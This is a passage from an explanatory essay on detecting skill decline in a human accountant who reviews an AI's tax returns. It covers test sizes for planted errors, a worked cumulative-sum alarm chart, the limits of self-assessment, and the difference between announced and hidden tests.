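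| Planted errors | Misses that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm if she still misses 10% | Chance of an alarm if she now misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 or more | 4% | 37% |
| 50 | 10 or more | 2% | 56% |
| 78 | 13 or more | 5% | 81% |
| 100 | 16 or more | 4% | 87% |

With 20 planted errors, the firm would probably not notice that her miss rate had doubled. It needs about 80 to have a good chance of noticing, which would take about 20 months at four a month. If the firm relied on the AI's real mistakes, it would take 32 years.

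Eighty planted errors are enough only if the firm knows her original miss rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from a test of the same size when it introduces the AI, each test needs about 160.

The firm can get an answer sooner by pooling its reviewers' results. Ten reviewers who each get four planted errors a month produce 80 results in two months, enough to detect a rise in missed errors across the team. The pooled results would reveal a general loss of skill, or an AI update that made errors harder to spot, but not which reviewers had got worse.

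### Watching for a change as it happens

A yearly test also can't show a decline until the year is over, whereas a cumulative-sum chart updates after every planted error. The Japanese endoscopy study used this kind of running total to track its doctors, and engineers use a version with an alarm to detect when a production process has gone wrong.

For each result, the chart adds a score that depends on how much likelier that result is at the bad rate than at the good one. A miss is twice as likely at a 20 percent miss rate as at 10 percent, and a catch is slightly less likely (0.8 against 0.9). The scores are the logarithms of these ratios:

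$$\ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} = 0.693 \qquad \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} = -0.118$$

The first is about six times the second, so the firm can add 6 points for each miss and subtract 1 for each catch. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset later misses and hide a decline. The alarm goes off when the total reaches 20.

Suppose the accountant misses a planted error, which raises her score from 0 to 6. She catches the next three (3), misses one (9), catches four (5), misses one (11), catches two (9), misses one (15), catches one (14) and misses another (20). That last miss, her fifth in 15 planted errors, triggers the chart's alarm.

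If her miss rate jumped to 20 percent, this chart would raise the alarm after about 37 planted errors on average, fewer than half as many as the fixed test would need. If her miss rate stayed at 10 percent, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every 250 planted errors. A higher threshold would make false alarms less frequent but would also take longer to detect a real decline.

At four planted errors a month, reaching 37 takes about nine months. On the illustrative curve, her miss rate would rise from 5 to 26 percent in that time without practice, so the chart would often lag well behind the decline. At ten a month, it would take less than four months. The firm also has to find out what caused an alarm. If several reviewers' charts rise just after an AI update, the AI's errors have probably become harder to spot, and refreshers in preparing returns may not help much.

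### Why not just ask her?

Asking the accountant whether she is getting worse would be much easier, but a favourable answer would be weak evidence that she isn't. The 30 airline pilots were confident of their skills and then flew below the licence standard. Some people do notice their own decline. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from an aviation safety group for the Americas, cites a survey in which a significant number of pilots reported that their manual skills had deteriorated.

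The fire simulation also gives reason to doubt self-ratings. The debriefed students rated their own learning about 0.8 to 1 standard deviation higher than the others did, but they did not perform significantly better. Students who rated their learning above the median also lost more skill over the following 12 weeks. They had done better during training, so they had more to lose. The questions were mostly about whether students understood their goals and mistakes, which isn't quite the same as asking how skilled they were. Still, a firm that used low ratings to predict who would lose the most skill would have picked the wrong people.

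The accountant has even less to go on than the students, who saw their score after every session.

### When people know it is a test

People usually try harder when they know someone is testing them. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, what a person can do when she makes an effort, from typical performance, what she does on an ordinary day. The operating tests for nuclear operators and the simulator checks for pilots mostly measure maximum performance. Frank and Kluge openly measured it in their skill test by telling each student in the instructions that a small town's water supply depended on the result.

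If the accountant knows Tuesday's returns are a test, she will read them more slowly than Monday's. An announced test can therefore reveal that she has forgotten how to classify overseas payments, but not that she has stopped reading that section on busy days.

Using both kinds of test can help separate the two problems. Suppose she catches 95 percent of errors in an announced test but only 70 percent of similar ones hidden in her normal work. She still has the skill, so a refresher would probably do little, and the firm should look at her workload or how much she trusts the AI. If she catches 70 percent in both, she has probably lost some skill and needs practice. The firm would need many planted errors in each test to be sure of the difference.

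Planted errors are useful as tests only while reviewers can't tell them from real ones. If they always appear in old clients' returns or arrive on the same day of the month, a reviewer will learn to spot them, and her results will improve while she misses the AI's real mistakes as often as before. It's fairer to tell reviewers that some returns contain planted errors without telling them which. Knowing this may make them read more carefully, but the measurement is still valid if they read every return with the same care. If the firm uses the results to discipline people, though, reviewers will have a strong reason to warn one another about which returns are tests.
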